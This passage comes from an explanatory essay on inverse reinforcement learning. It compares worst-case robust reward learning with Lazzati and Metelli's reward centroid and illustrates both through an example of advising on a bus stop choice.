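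With a finite sample, Rob-ReL comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case error with high probability, and the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires a reward function that satisfies every constraint with some slack. This excludes an agent known to be exactly optimal, because no policy can outperform an optimal one under any reward function, so the optimality constraint has no slack.

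In the one experiment, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't establish whether she preferred steering right or left. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test the guarantee for finite samples.

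A worst case also needs limits. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, every option's largest regret may be infinite, so Lazzati and Metelli keep all rewards between 0 and 1. This is less innocent than it looks. Suppose Ann and Bob consider every reward function that fits the woman's ordinary mornings and stays within some limits:

| Limits on each reward | Value of the left stop minus the right stop |
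|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| −1 to 1 | −0.8 to 2 |
| −10 to 10 | −17 to 19 |

With the narrowest limits, the left stop is better under every feasible reward function, so the remaining disagreement doesn't affect the choice. With the other two sets of limits, minimax regret still favours the left stop, though only narrowly for the widest. Maximin gives a tie in both cases, because either walk could have the lowest reward allowed.

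### Averaging over the rewards that fit

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that the worst-case rule can be too conservative and hard to compute. They propose minimising the average regret over the feasible set instead. Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, this amounts to planning with the average reward function, which they call the centroid.

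The average depends on how one weights the feasible reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior can favour some policies before any data arrive, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the reward functions. They instead use a uniform prior over a set that limits the agent's value function and how much value each mistake loses, rather than the rewards themselves. Every policy they consider is then optimal for an equally large share of the set.

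With this prior the centroid has a simple formula. For Boltzmann choice, up to rescaling, it is

$$\bar R(s,a) = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

For the walking woman, this gives 0 for the walk left, ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for the walk right, and 0 for both walks back. The friend therefore books the left stop. For entropy-regularised agents, the centroid is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Up to scale, this is the reward function that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when the value function is 0 everywhere. For an agent who never makes mistakes, the centroid assigns 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to the others. In states the agent never visits, every action gets the same reward.

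All three centroids favour repeating what the agent did. In the original environment this is safe, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid there is also optimal for the agent's true reward function. On the bus morning, repeating the woman's choice assumes what is in dispute, because under $R_2$ she went left only for the walk back. Fu and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that the reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ could lead to errors in new environments, and they added assumptions to avoid them.

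Observers don't need much data to find the centroid. For a mistake-free agent who visits $m$ states, $N$ demonstrations reveal it exactly with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

where $p$ is the smallest probability that a single demonstration reaches any given one of these states. (Each demonstration must also have at least as many steps as the environment has states.) With 20 visited states, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 60 demonstrations are enough. For the two noisy models, the number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. These guarantees concern the centroid, and put no limit on how badly the woman might fare at the left stop.

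The simulations used a grid of 100 squares and a second grid in which every move went the opposite way. On the second grid, planning with the centroid mostly repeated the demonstrated moves, much like a policy designed to imitate the expert directly. Lazzati and Metelli present these simulations as illustrations, and they don't measure how well the resulting plan would serve an expert with a particular reward function.

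Lazzati and Metelli's prior also changes with the environment and the behavioural model. An observer who watched the same woman in two towns would need two priors over her rewards, because a prior that treats all policies equally in one town may not do so in the other. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they use the prior only as a mathematical tool and don't believe the true reward function came from it. This is a fair answer for someone with no opinion about the woman, but it gives Ann and Bob no reason to abandon the opinions they already have.

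If Ann and Bob adopted the same rule and the same set, they would give the friend the same advice, but they can't learn from the woman's record which rule to adopt. Manski accepts that we can call a choice between undominated options reasonable but not optimal. He adds that someone who settled on a single theory could claim to have found the optimal choice, but that the claim would be fragile.

Ann and Bob agree on the value of learning the woman's reward function. If Ann books the left stop, she expects to lose 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 because she doesn't know it. If Bob books the right stop, he expects to lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the same reason. So each would give up to 0.2 of the woman's reward that morning to let her choose the stop herself.
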